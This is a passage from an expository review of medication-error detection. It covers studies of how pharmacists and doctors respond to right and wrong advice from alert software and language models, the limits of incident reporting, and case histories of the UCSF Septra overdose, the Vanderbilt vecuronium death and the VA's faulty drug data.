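A review of the records found no infection or clot caused by the delays. Still, the alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay or omission that the board considered serious. The researchers did not count the bleeding the alert may have prevented, and Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the benefits could have outweighed the harms.

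The alert correctly identified the interaction, but some patients needed one of the drugs urgently enough to justify the risk, and others needed to stay on warfarin. Software that blocks an order therefore has to account correctly for the patient's needs as well as the drug interaction.

### Wrong advice from newer programs

Researchers have also planted errors in the advice of programs that recognize pills or recommend doses. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists compare pictures of filled bottles with pictures of the right drug. Each pharmacist made 100 checks alone and 100 with a program's advice. Half saw only whether the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched, while the others also saw a chart of the program's confidence.

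The program normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose pictures that included many of its mistakes. It advised the wrong decision in 18 of the 100 checks. The paper reports 21% because it also counts three cases in which the program misidentified the pills but still correctly advised rejecting them.

Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 81% of the wrongly filled bottles, close to the 79% of filling errors that pharmacists caught while being observed in a real hospital. When the program correctly advised rejection, they rejected 92% with the simple display and 96% with the confidence chart. False alarms affected the pharmacists less than the students. Pharmacists accepted 95% of correctly filled bottles when working alone. When the program wrongly advised rejection, they accepted 81% with the simple display and 86% with the chart.

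The program's more dangerous mistake for patients is approving the wrong drug. When it did, pharmacists rejected 77% of the bottles with the simple display and 83% with the chart. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the program's confidence protected pharmacists against bad advice. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the percentages represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. A difference of two decisions is far too small to support that conclusion, or to show whether wrong approvals made pharmacists less careful than they were without the program.

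Harder pictures may also have caused some of the drop in accuracy after wrong advice. The pictures shown with wrong advice were ones the program had misidentified, and the pharmacists checked different drugs when working alone. In Kim and colleagues' later experiment, 93% of the program's errors involved drugs of the same color and shape, which a person could easily confuse too.

The eye-tracking data from these pharmacists have the same problem. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the pharmacists typically looked at the filled pills for 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. They may have looked longer because they noticed a conflict and checked it, or because the pills were harder to tell apart.

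Intensive care doctors also rejected most bad advice in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw a recommendation for each patient, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had written all six recommendations and made two of them unsafe.

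Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% given in the paper's abstract also counts cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The doctors said they would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations, which might delay treatment. However, two doctors can reasonably prefer different doses for the same patient.

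The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe could make 83% an overestimate of how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The doctors had also chosen their own dose before they saw the recommendation, so they had something to compare it with. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look at the chart or the monitor any more often to work out what was wrong. The nurse persuaded them to change their decision in only 5% of her attempts.

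### Language models as a second checker

Language models can read a whole prescription alongside the patient's notes, so researchers have tested whether they help pharmacists find errors that ordinary rules don't cover. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 complex cases containing 91 prescribing errors, based on errors that pharmacists in Singapore had reported. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with written advice from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They got credit for an error only if they identified it and proposed a safe fix.

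The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model's help. They found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm when they had its help, about one and a half times the share they found alone. The model by itself found 52% of these serious errors.

These gains could easily be due to chance. A test comparing pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together found no significant difference in overall accuracy (P = 0.38). The study had six pharmacists, each reviewing seven or eight cases per round, so it could have missed a real benefit. It doesn't establish that there is a benefit, although its abstract says that a well-integrated model can improve professionals' performance.

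Pharmacists' accuracy on wrong doses fell from 52% to 43% when they had the model's help. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on general text instead of current dosing guidelines, and they compare the result with research in which wrong AI advice misled radiologists. This explanation is plausible, but the published results don't show how often pharmacists gave up a correct answer after reading a wrong one. The drop could also be due to chance, but it is worth testing in a larger study because wrong doses are among the most common prescribing errors.

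The 91 errors came from reports of mistakes that pharmacists had caught, so the study doesn't show whether a model would help with the kinds they usually overlook.

### The Shanghai prescriptions

A hospital pharmacy team in Shanghai reported a much larger benefit in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, September 2026). Two pharmacists with one or two years of experience reviewed 213 real prescriptions from the previous autumn. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked without help and the other had advice from Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on the hospital's own hardware. The software gave the model the relevant parts of the official package insert for each drug.

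Two supervising pharmacists had decided that 62 of the prescriptions contained an error. The junior pharmacists found 34 of these (55%) working alone and 61 (98%) with the model. They were no more likely to reject a good prescription with the model, and the average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. The team had run the model beforehand, so the times don't include the 15 to 30 seconds it needed for each prescription.

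Almost all of the improvement in detection came from the model, which flagged all 62 errors. It also raised 15 false alarms. The pharmacists contributed by dismissing ten of these, but they accepted the other five and overrode one correct alert.

The pharmacists working with the model may have been better at rejecting false alarms than the main results suggest. The supervisors later rechecked prescriptions that they had passed but a reviewer or the model had flagged, and decided that three contained errors. The pharmacists had flagged all three, so by the revised count they accepted only two of 12 false alarms. However, the supervisors knew that these prescriptions had been flagged, which may have influenced them.

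| Experiment | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students with drug alerts (Lyell and colleagues) | 92% | 64% |
| Pharmacists advised to reject a filled bottle (Lester and colleagues) | 92–96% | 14–19% |
| Intensive care doctors with recommended doses (Festor and colleagues) | 71% | 17% |
| Junior pharmacists with a language model (Liu and colleagues) | 98% | 33% |

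The professionals accepted much less wrong advice than the students did. Two likely reasons are experience and ease of checking. The pharmacists looking at pill bottles could compare two pictures in seconds, and every alert in Shanghai came with the passage from the package insert that supposedly supported it. The students had to open the reference and find the relevant entry themselves. None of these experiments varied only the effort of checking, so the explanation based on ease of checking is a guess.

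The Shanghai sample shows that the model helped pharmacists enforce the package insert, but not how many injuries it would prevent. The sample contained no dangerous drug interactions and no confirmed contraindications. In 51 of the cases, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis, but some of these patients may have received the right drug from a doctor who forgot to record a diagnosis, as often happened with the Taiwanese MedGuard system.

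In the Singapore study, people and models together did not detect significantly more errors overall than either did alone, although Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. Reference material also had different effects in the two studies. In Shanghai, the package inserts reduced the share of prescriptions for which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. In Singapore, the hospital's drug guidelines barely changed Claude's accuracy, which was 49% with them and 51% without.

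### When the model misses the error

Because the model in Shanghai missed none of the 62 errors, the trial could not test what pharmacists do when a model wrongly passes a prescription. The students' results suggest such misses could be the greatest danger. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists might rely on the alerts and neglect everything else, and the halved review time makes that worry reasonable.

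Models miss many errors in harder tests. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five models 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition in April 2026. The models found between 45% and 70% of the 270 problems. A newer version of Qwen than the one in Shanghai identified only seven of the 41 drugs that did not suit the diagnosis. The competition cases were probably harder, and Huang and colleagues did not supply the package inserts. Their main score ignored false alarms, so a model that flagged everything could have scored well.

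*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which researchers planted errors in a language model's advice about diagnosis, not drugs. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. About 70% did. Those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice.

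Every physician in that trial had access to the model, so the trial can't show whether bad advice made them do worse than they would have done alone. Good advice may have raised one group's scores while bad advice barely changed the other's. Lyell and colleagues avoided this problem by including scenarios with no alerts.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

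The models in the Singapore and Shanghai trials are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how many errors a current model would find. How people respond to a model's advice may change more slowly. Lyell and colleagues point out that people tend to rely more on highly accurate automation, which makes them less likely to notice when it fails. A better model could therefore reduce the total number of missed errors while pharmacists catch a smaller share of those the model misses.

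### Rarer errors and more false alarms

The Shanghai pharmacists had good reason to trust the model, because 62 of its 77 alerts were correct by the original count. That proportion depended partly on how common errors were. Supervisors had judged 29% of the prescriptions inappropriate, and Liu and colleagues think the share may be lower in many clinics. They calculated how the positive predictive value (the proportion of alerts that are correct) would vary with the error rate if the model still caught every error and wrongly flagged 10% of good prescriptions. The table shows their calculation per 1,000 prescriptions, with a row added for an error rate of 1%.

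| Prescriptions with an error | Correct alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29% | 291 | 71 | 80% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 35% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |

As errors become rarer, there are fewer correct alerts but about as many false alarms. At an error rate of 1%, 10 of every 11 alerts would be wrong, and pharmacists might start dismissing them as readily as doctors dismiss ordinary alerts. The 1% row is plausible, since pharmacists in Paris intervened on about 0.8% of order lines, although that counts only the problems they caught and recorded.

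The Shanghai pharmacists accepted 86% of the model's alerts, but in a clinic with fewer prescription errors they might trust the model less and accept fewer alerts, even if it were just as accurate. A newer model that raised fewer false alarms would reduce this problem. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of good prescriptions, about half of its alerts would be correct even if only 1% of prescriptions contained errors.

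A hospital using such a model can monitor false alarms by checking the alerts that pharmacists dismiss. To find errors that both the model and the pharmacists miss, it also has to review unflagged prescriptions, which Liu and colleagues recommend doing regularly. If experienced pharmacists reviewed a random sample without seeing the model's output, the hospital could estimate how many errors were getting through and whether that number grew as staff came to trust the model.

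## Incident reports and case histories

Reviewing a sample of prescriptions for missed errors takes time, and many hospitals rely instead on incident reports, in which staff describe errors. A good report can show how an error happened and who stopped it, but reports cover only the errors that someone noticed and took the time to write up.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, found that staff had reported few of the errors that auditors identified in 3,291 patient records from two Sydney teaching hospitals. The records apparently came from the same admissions as the earlier audits of ordering software there. Observers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, repeated the comparison between audits and staff reports at two Australian children's hospitals.

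| | Adult hospitals | Children's hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potentially harmful prescribing errors that auditors found | 539 | 2,224 |
| Of these, errors that staff had caught, according to the records | 118 (22%) | 580 (26%) |
| Of these, errors that staff had reported | 7 (1.3%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Administration errors that observers saw | 2,043 doses with an error | 2,883 errors |
| Administration errors that staff reported | 0 | 0 |

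Staff reported no more than 6% of the potentially harmful prescribing errors they caught in the adult hospitals, and about 4% in the children's hospitals. They were recorded as catching about a quarter of all such errors, so the incident systems would have missed the rest even if staff had reported every catch. The true share caught may be higher because some catches leave no record, as Macquarie University notes in its summary of the adult study.

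Minor errors were even less likely to appear in incident reports. The auditors found 12,567 prescribing errors of all kinds in the adult hospitals, and staff had reported about 15 of them. Seven of the 15 were among the 539 important errors, so an important error was about 20 times as likely to be reported as a minor one. That ratio is very rough because there were so few reports.

Chance could explain why the adult hospitals had no reports of administration errors. If nurses had reported these errors at the same rate as prescribing errors, the 2,043 doses would have produced only two or three reports. The same calculation for the children's hospitals gives about nine, so chance is unlikely to explain the lack of reports there. Of the errors observers saw in the children's hospitals, 144 had harmed a child. Nurses may not have reported errors because they hadn't noticed them.

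Counts of incident reports are a poor guide to which step is most dangerous. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* (Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman, 2020) covers 775 reports from Sweden, in which incidents were as common in prescribing as in administration. If Swedish nurses leave most administration errors unreported, those errors could be far more common than prescribing errors.

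Incident report counts are also unreliable for comparing hospitals. Of the two adult hospitals in Sydney, the one with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors, though two hospitals are too few to establish a general rule.

### What large collections of reports show

Straka, Gaunt and Grissinger (2017), in *Errors Originating in Hospital and Health-System Outpatient Pharmacies*, analyzed 1,044 outpatient pharmacy errors that Pennsylvania hospitals reported to a state agency between 2005 and 2016. In 587 cases (56%) the error reached the patient, which here means the drug had left the pharmacy's control.

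The reports cover a tiny fraction of the errors. Straka and colleagues cite an estimate that pharmacies get 1.7% of prescriptions wrong, or about four a day in a pharmacy that fills 250. At that rate, a single pharmacy would make 1,044 errors in about eight months.

The 56% also combines very different kinds of error. When the pharmacy supplied the wrong drug, the wrong amount, or another patient's medicine, the error reached the patient in 476 of 552 cases (86%). Other errors, including mistakes in a patient's medication list, reached the patient in 23% of cases. Neither percentage measures how often pharmacists miss an error, because many catches go unreported.

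The descriptions are more useful than the percentages because they show who notices an error after the pharmacy has missed it, often the patient or the pharmacist at the next refill. One pharmacy emptied pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, out of a dispensing robot and refilled the slot with the antidepressant Paxil. Two pravastatin tablets had apparently stayed behind, and a patient found them in a bottle of Paxil and brought them back. Another patient got half the prescribed dose of trazodone, slept badly, and noticed that the pills looked different but said nothing. The pharmacy found that error at the next refill. In a third case, a pharmacist checking reports found an error that had continued for ten months.

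Hospitals can also use incident reports to track errors when they change their software. Helsinki University Hospital received 23,492 reports of medication errors between January 2018 and May 2021, while installing a new record system. *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital* (Lindén-Lahti, Kivivuori and colleagues, 2022) found that reports rose briefly after each phase of the installation and then returned to their earlier level. Staff reported fewer errors in dispensing and administration, but more in ordering.

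Reported ordering errors may have risen because doctors made more of them with the new software, or because nurses stopped correcting them silently. According to Lindén-Lahti and colleagues, nurses could previously give a drug regardless of the original order. A nurse who knew the right dose could give it, and the doctor's mistake would go unreported. Bar-code scanning depends on a correct order, so the nurse now has to get the mistake fixed, and someone may report it. The hospital also changed the categories on its reporting form in 2021, which makes the trend even harder to interpret.

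One of the new ordering errors involved levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that patients often take in one dose on some days of the week and a different dose on the others. The old software accepted this schedule as a single order. In the new system, the doctor had to create two orders and link them, and could not just continue the list of drugs the patient took at home. Levothyroxine rose from 14th to 5th among the drugs named in error reports, although the hospital was using less of it.

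Lindén-Lahti and colleagues also examined 96 severe errors connected with the new system (the paper's abstract says 92). "Severe" includes errors that could have caused serious harm but did not. Of the 96, 55 reached a patient, 24 were near misses, and 17 were hazards that staff had noticed even earlier. The researchers attributed 53 to the way people used the system, 23 to technical faults, and 20 to both. That division is debatable. In the levothyroxine problem, for example, a doctor who forgets to link two orders has made a mistake in using the system, but the old software never required the link.

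Doctors filed 38% of the reports of severe errors connected with the system, compared with 5% of all medication error reports. Many of the problems involved ordering, so doctors were well placed to notice them. They may also have been more willing to report an error when they could blame the software.

### Thirty-nine tablets in San Francisco

Individual cases can show how an error gets past several people in a row. In 2013, a 16-year-old boy at a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed about 39 antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, attended the hospital's investigation, interviewed the people involved, and made this the central case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

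A boy with a rare genetic disease had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. The doctor entered an order, and a pharmacist asked her to correct the dose to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. According to Salber (2015) in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, the software had kept the unit from her original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. When she typed 160, the software multiplied it by the boy's weight, so the dose came to about 38.5 tablets, one for each kilogram he weighed.

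A clearer screen could have prevented this error. In Radio Health Journal's *Digitizing Medicine* (2015), Wachter argues that the choice of unit should be as obvious as whether caps lock is on.

The software alerted the doctor and then the pharmacist to the dose, and both dismissed the alert. Either could have stopped the order by reading it. But in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter describes the pharmacist sharing a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues while alerts appeared on nearly every order. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) adds that the software did little to distinguish the dangerous alerts from the rest.

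The order then went to a $7 million robot, which packaged the tablets. Wachter thinks that a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist about the order. That is plausible, although the nurse later had the same pile of tablets in front of her and still gave them. A technician, though, would have had a pharmacist nearby to ask.

A nurse working on an unfamiliar ward found a dose odd and thought of asking the nurse in charge, but that nurse was busy, according to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016). She scanned the first tablet instead, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. Wachter says the scanner's job at that stage is "to defend the order", so it could not show that the order was wrong. A phone call to the pharmacy or an upper dose limit that nobody could override might have stopped the error.

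The boy and his mother were the last people who could have objected to the dose, but she had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he took them all. Staff discovered the overdose only after he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling that left him "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He later had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived and spent about an extra week in intensive care.

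Wachter counts five or six chances to catch the error. If five independent checks each caught 80% of such errors, only about one error in 3,000 would get past all of them. The checks at UCSF were not independent, because people took each earlier approval as evidence that the order was right. The doctor and the pharmacist had each dismissed a warning about the dose, but the nurse reasoned that both had approved it, and then that the scanner had as well.

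Wachter still believes that computers make hospitals safer overall. UCSF changed both its software and its procedures after the overdose.

### The wrong vial at Vanderbilt

On December 26, 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee gave a patient a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative. Federal inspectors later interviewed the staff and examined the dispensing cabinet's records. ZDoggMD, a physician's website, published long extracts from their report.

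The patient was waiting for a scan and felt claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The radiology nurses declined to give it because she would need monitoring afterwards. Her own nurse said she would not need monitoring, and asked a colleague who was helping across the unit to go down and give the drug.

| Time | What happened | What could have stopped the error |
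| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:47–2:49 p.m. | The doctor's order for Versed arrives, and the pharmacy verifies it | No error yet |
| 2:59 p.m. | The nurse can't find Versed on the patient's list in the cabinet. She switches to override, types "VE" and takes the first drug shown, vecuronium | A call to the pharmacy, or a search that required more letters |
| Minutes later | She reads the mixing directions on the back of the vial but doesn't recheck the name. She writes "Versed" on the bag | Reading the name, or a second nurse's check |
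| On reaching radiology | She checks who the patient is, gives the drug and leaves | A bar-code scan, since nobody had ordered vecuronium |
| About the next half hour | The patient lies alone. Staff can see her on camera, but not whether she is breathing | Monitoring, which might have saved her despite the error |
| By 3:45 p.m. | A transporter finds her unresponsive, and staff restart her heart | Too late to prevent the injury |

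Vecuronium paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves a person conscious. The patient suffered severe brain damage and died soon after 1 a.m. the next day.

The order at Vanderbilt was correct, unlike the UCSF order, whose error was repeated at every later step. A pharmacist had verified the Vanderbilt order ten minutes before the nurse bypassed pharmacist review. Hospital policy allowed staff to skip this review if waiting would harm the patient. In this case, the alternative was to send the patient back to her room and reschedule the scan.

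The cabinet made the mistake easier. The nurse may have failed to find Versed because the cabinet listed it as midazolam, and typing two letters was enough to bring up vecuronium, which can kill an unventilated patient. Vecuronium would not have matched the first three letters of "Versed", so ISMP's five-letter minimum would have prevented this match, but it would not have prevented a nurse's failure to read a label.

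The inspectors faulted the nurse for giving the wrong drug and leaving the patient unmonitored. They also criticized the hospital, whose policies listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but did not explain how or how often to monitor a patient after giving any drug.

### Wrong drug data at Veterans Affairs

In both of those cases, people could have found the error by looking at the tablets or the vial. Errors are harder for clinicians to catch when the software gives them wrong information about what a patient is taking. This happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which in 2020 began replacing its record system with one from Oracle Health, formerly Cerner.

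Many veterans get care at more than one VA hospital. When a doctor at a hospital on VA's old health record system orders a drug, the software looks up the patient's other drugs and allergies in a shared database and checks for conflicts. The database identifies each drug by a code number. The VA inspector general's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes a programming error in the new system that sent wrong code numbers for prescriptions filled by VA's mail-order pharmacy. That pharmacy fills about 80% of VA's outpatient prescriptions. The software could then check the wrong drug and fail to warn a doctor on the old system about a dangerous combination.

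The first wrong codes dated from October 2020, but staff at a hospital on the old system didn't discover the problem until March 31, 2023. Oracle's testers had checked that the data reached the database, but not that the data were still accurate when doctors on the old system used them.

Oracle corrected the code for new prescriptions within a week of the discovery. It did not correct the old entries, and VA eventually decided to let them expire by April 2024. Investigators also found other faults that had left drug and allergy records missing, duplicated or wrong. VA could not tell which patients these faults had affected, so it treated everyone with a prescription or recorded allergy at one of the new sites, about 250,000 people, as at risk.

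Staff had to do by hand what the software was supposed to do. Before prescribing for a patient who had been treated at a site on the new system, they ran a series of manual safety checks, which the inspector general considered "unsustainable", according to MDedge. The hospital in Columbus, Ohio, one of the first five on the system, hired nine more clinical pharmacists, an increase of 62%. Its pharmacy leaders devised about 29 workarounds on top of the seven a national team had already created. The workarounds kept prescriptions moving, but the inspectors worried that having so many would lead to new errors.

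Nobody knows how many wrong prescriptions the manual checks stopped, or how many patients came to harm. SOFREP's *A quarter of a million VA patients may get the wrong meds* recounts one case that the inspector general's office described to Congress. A veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder and a brain injury entered a rehabilitation facility that used the old system, which did not display a drug he had been prescribed at a hospital using the new one. He therefore went without the drug, deteriorated over five days and needed emergency treatment.

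VA halted further installations in April 2023 to fix the five existing sites (Healthcare Innovation, *VA OIG Finds Patient Safety Issues With EHR Pharmacy Transition*). By November 2026 it was planning to double the rollout in 2027 (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*). That month a former Oracle employee alleged that the company had laid her off for warning about poor training and unresolved clinical problems (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). It is unclear whether Oracle has fixed all the faults in the drug data.

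### Why so few catches become case histories

Case histories can show how a check fails, but not how often, because investigators choose cases in which someone came to harm, and a patient usually comes to harm only when every check has failed. Read alone, these cases can therefore make it seem that clinicians hardly ever catch errors. If a nurse at another hospital had looked at 39 tablets and phoned the pharmacy, the doctor would have corrected the order, and the case would probably not have become the subject of a book.

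Harmful errors don't always become public. In The Hospitalist's *Bob Wachter's New Book Examines Healthcare in Digital Age*, Wachter explains that the UCSF overdose became public because he wanted to write about it and the hospital's leaders, the clinicians, the boy and his mother all agreed. UCSF fired none of the staff involved. Vanderbilt dismissed its nurse within about a week and did not report the death to the state health department, although the law required it to. Federal inspectors interviewed the nurse more than ten months later.

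Voluntary reports are prone to a similar bias. *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals* warns that staff may mainly report incidents they find extraordinary or especially important. Still, some reporting systems receive many reports of caught errors. In *The nature, severity and causes of medication incidents*, 831 of 1,013 reports from Australian community pharmacies (82%) were near misses. In the Pennsylvania reports, 44% of the errors had not reached the patient.

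Most of the Australian reports (61%) concerned prescribing, so the pharmacists were often recording a doctor's mistake. The Pennsylvania reports dealt mostly with the pharmacies' own errors, and a pharmacist who corrects her own mistake before anyone else sees it has less reason to report it. The difference between the two sets of reports therefore doesn't mean that Australian pharmacists catch more errors.

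Even a fatal error can go unrecognized. The Vanderbilt nurse believed she had given Versed, and first told the doctors so. She had put the leftover drug in a bag and handed it to the patient's own nurse, who read the label within 15 minutes. If the first nurse had thrown the vial away, the doctors might have concluded that a seriously ill patient had stopped breathing after a sedative, a known risk.
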